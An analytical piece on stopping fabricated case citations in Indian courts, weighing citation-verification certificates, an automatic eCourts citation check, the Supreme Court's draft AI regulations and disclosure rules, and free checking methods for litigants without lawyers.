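Law and Other Things proposes that the Bar Council of India require a certificate of verification with every written submission that cites case law. The filer would take each citation from an approved database and attach a reference that the database generates. Courts would not accept a submission containing a citation that isn't in any approved database.

The plan needs three changes. Its list of databases includes SCC Online, Manupatra and Indian Kanoon but omits e-SCR, the free official source. The Bar Council has no power over parties-in-person and cannot decide what a court accepts, so the rule should come from the courts. Finally, a database reference proves only that a judgment exists, and both *Everest Kento* and *Canara Bank* would have had one.

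For each authority, a better certificate would list where the filer found it, which paragraph the argument relies on and who read that paragraph. The filer would attach the pages. This takes a few minutes if someone has already done the check, and the same certificate applies whether the citation came from a chatbot, a website or a colleague.

Naming the person who read the judgment makes it much harder to blame a client or a junior afterwards, as the advocate in *Deepak Raheja* tried to do. Some careless lawyers will still sign without reading, but having to attach the page prompts the filer to open the judgment, which a signature alone does not.

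### Automatic checks in the eCourts filing system

The other proposal from Law and Other Things is a "Citation Integrity Module" in eCourts, the national electronic filing system. By September 2025 the system served 5,187 court establishments and had received about 9.2 million cases. When someone submitted a document, the module would look up each cited case and search the judgment for the quoted passage. It would show the judge a warning about a faulty filing before the hearing, but would not reject the filing.

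This idea is promising because matching text is simple for a computer and does not require a language model. Searching for the passage would have caught all six citations in the NCLT's order, including the three that an existence search misses. The module could also check every filing, which no registry or judge has time to do.

Gaps in the database are the biggest practical risk, because real cases missing from it would look fake. Misprints, poor scans and differences between publishers' texts would cause more false alarms. Even if the module wrongly flagged only 1% of genuine citations, about one in ten submissions with ten genuine citations would carry a warning, and judges might soon learn to ignore the warnings.

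The filer should therefore see the warning first and be able to correct the reference or upload the judgment. Only unresolved warnings need to reach the judge. Neutral citations would reduce false alarms, because the module would not have to interpret several publishers' numbering systems.

The proposed module also covers only documents filed through eCourts, so it would miss fake cases that judges and officials cite in their own orders. Courts and departments should run the same check on a draft order before anyone signs it. An automatic match can't show that a genuine passage supports the argument, so the filer would still have to read the passage.

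The Supreme Court of India's draft AI regulations would allow courts to use AI to verify citations, with prior written approval and human supervision. The draft also provides for an AI Content Verification Authority to maintain standards and tools for checking AI-generated content. It does not require anyone to build a citation checker for court filings.

### Disclosure and certificate rules by late 2026

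No Indian court appears to have had a general rule in force by early December requiring advocates to disclose AI use or certify their citations, though searches may have missed a local practice direction. The existing rules are for people who work in the courts. *Supreme Court Publishes Draft Regulations On AI Use In Judiciary, Invites Feedback* (Bakshi, 2026) mentions guidelines from the Kerala and Gujarat High Courts for their district judiciary. According to Law and Other Things, the Kerala policy covers judges, staff, interns and law clerks, and requires them to verify AI results in official databases.

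The draft Supreme Court regulations would require courts, parties and lawyers to declare their use of AI. The association of advocates who file cases in the Supreme Court asked the court to drop the requirement for lawyers' own filings, Choudhury reports in *SCAORA seeks removal of mandatory AI disclosure requirement for lawyers*. Justice Prathiba M. Singh of the Delhi High Court also questioned the need to introduce disclosure immediately, Thyagarajan reports in *AI disclosure will make lawyers’ lives difficult*. She wants the Supreme Court to develop an AI platform for the judiciary.

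A briefing for businesses by the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, *Draft Regulations for use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts 2026* (2026), calls the duty onerous. It warns that clients may need an auditable record of which AI system their advocate used, how it generated the material and which source documents they relied on. This would require a lot of paperwork even if the lawyer only used a chatbot to shorten a paragraph, and the record would not show that a cited case is real.

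If the Supreme Court adopts only one requirement, it should choose a certificate about the citations over disclosure of AI use. Disclosure would alert the judge and the other side to check the citations more closely, but a lawyer who copied a fake case from an article would have nothing to disclose.

Chief Justice Surya Kant seems to favour some form of disclosure. At a legal education conference in Hyderabad on 21 November, he asked the organisers to draft model rules on disclosing material uses of AI, according to The Pioneer's *CJI Surya Kant calls for AI disclosure rules*. He urged lawyers and students to check AI output against primary sources and warned against relying only on AI detectors to prove misconduct. His request is not a rule, but limiting disclosure to "material" uses would be useful because it could exclude spelling corrections and similar help.

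### Checking without a paid database

A party-in-person can complete the first three steps and the last for free. e-SCR covers the Supreme Court, the eCourts portal covers the High Courts, and Indian Kanoon lets users search both at once. If a judgment appears on Indian Kanoon, it is sensible to download the official copy as well and give the judge the neutral citation.

The fourth step is harder without a subscription or legal training. A litigant can usually tell whether courts still follow a case by reading the most recent judgments that cite it. They can also rely on a recent Supreme Court decision, which has had less time to go out of date. If they are still unsure, they can tell the judge so, which is far better than presenting the case as settled law.

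Language is another obstacle, since the higher courts write mostly in English. Jagran reports that courts are using tools such as SUVAS to translate judgments into more than 15 languages. A translation can help a Marathi speaker decide whether a case is relevant, but any quotation should come from the original text.

Litigants can also cite fewer cases. The eviction in the Bombay case depended mainly on one section of the rent statute and the wording of a licence, both of which Yasin could read for himself. A judge can consider an argument based on those texts even if it cites no precedent. One relevant judgment with a copy attached would have helped the company more than a list that led to a search for *Jyoti*.
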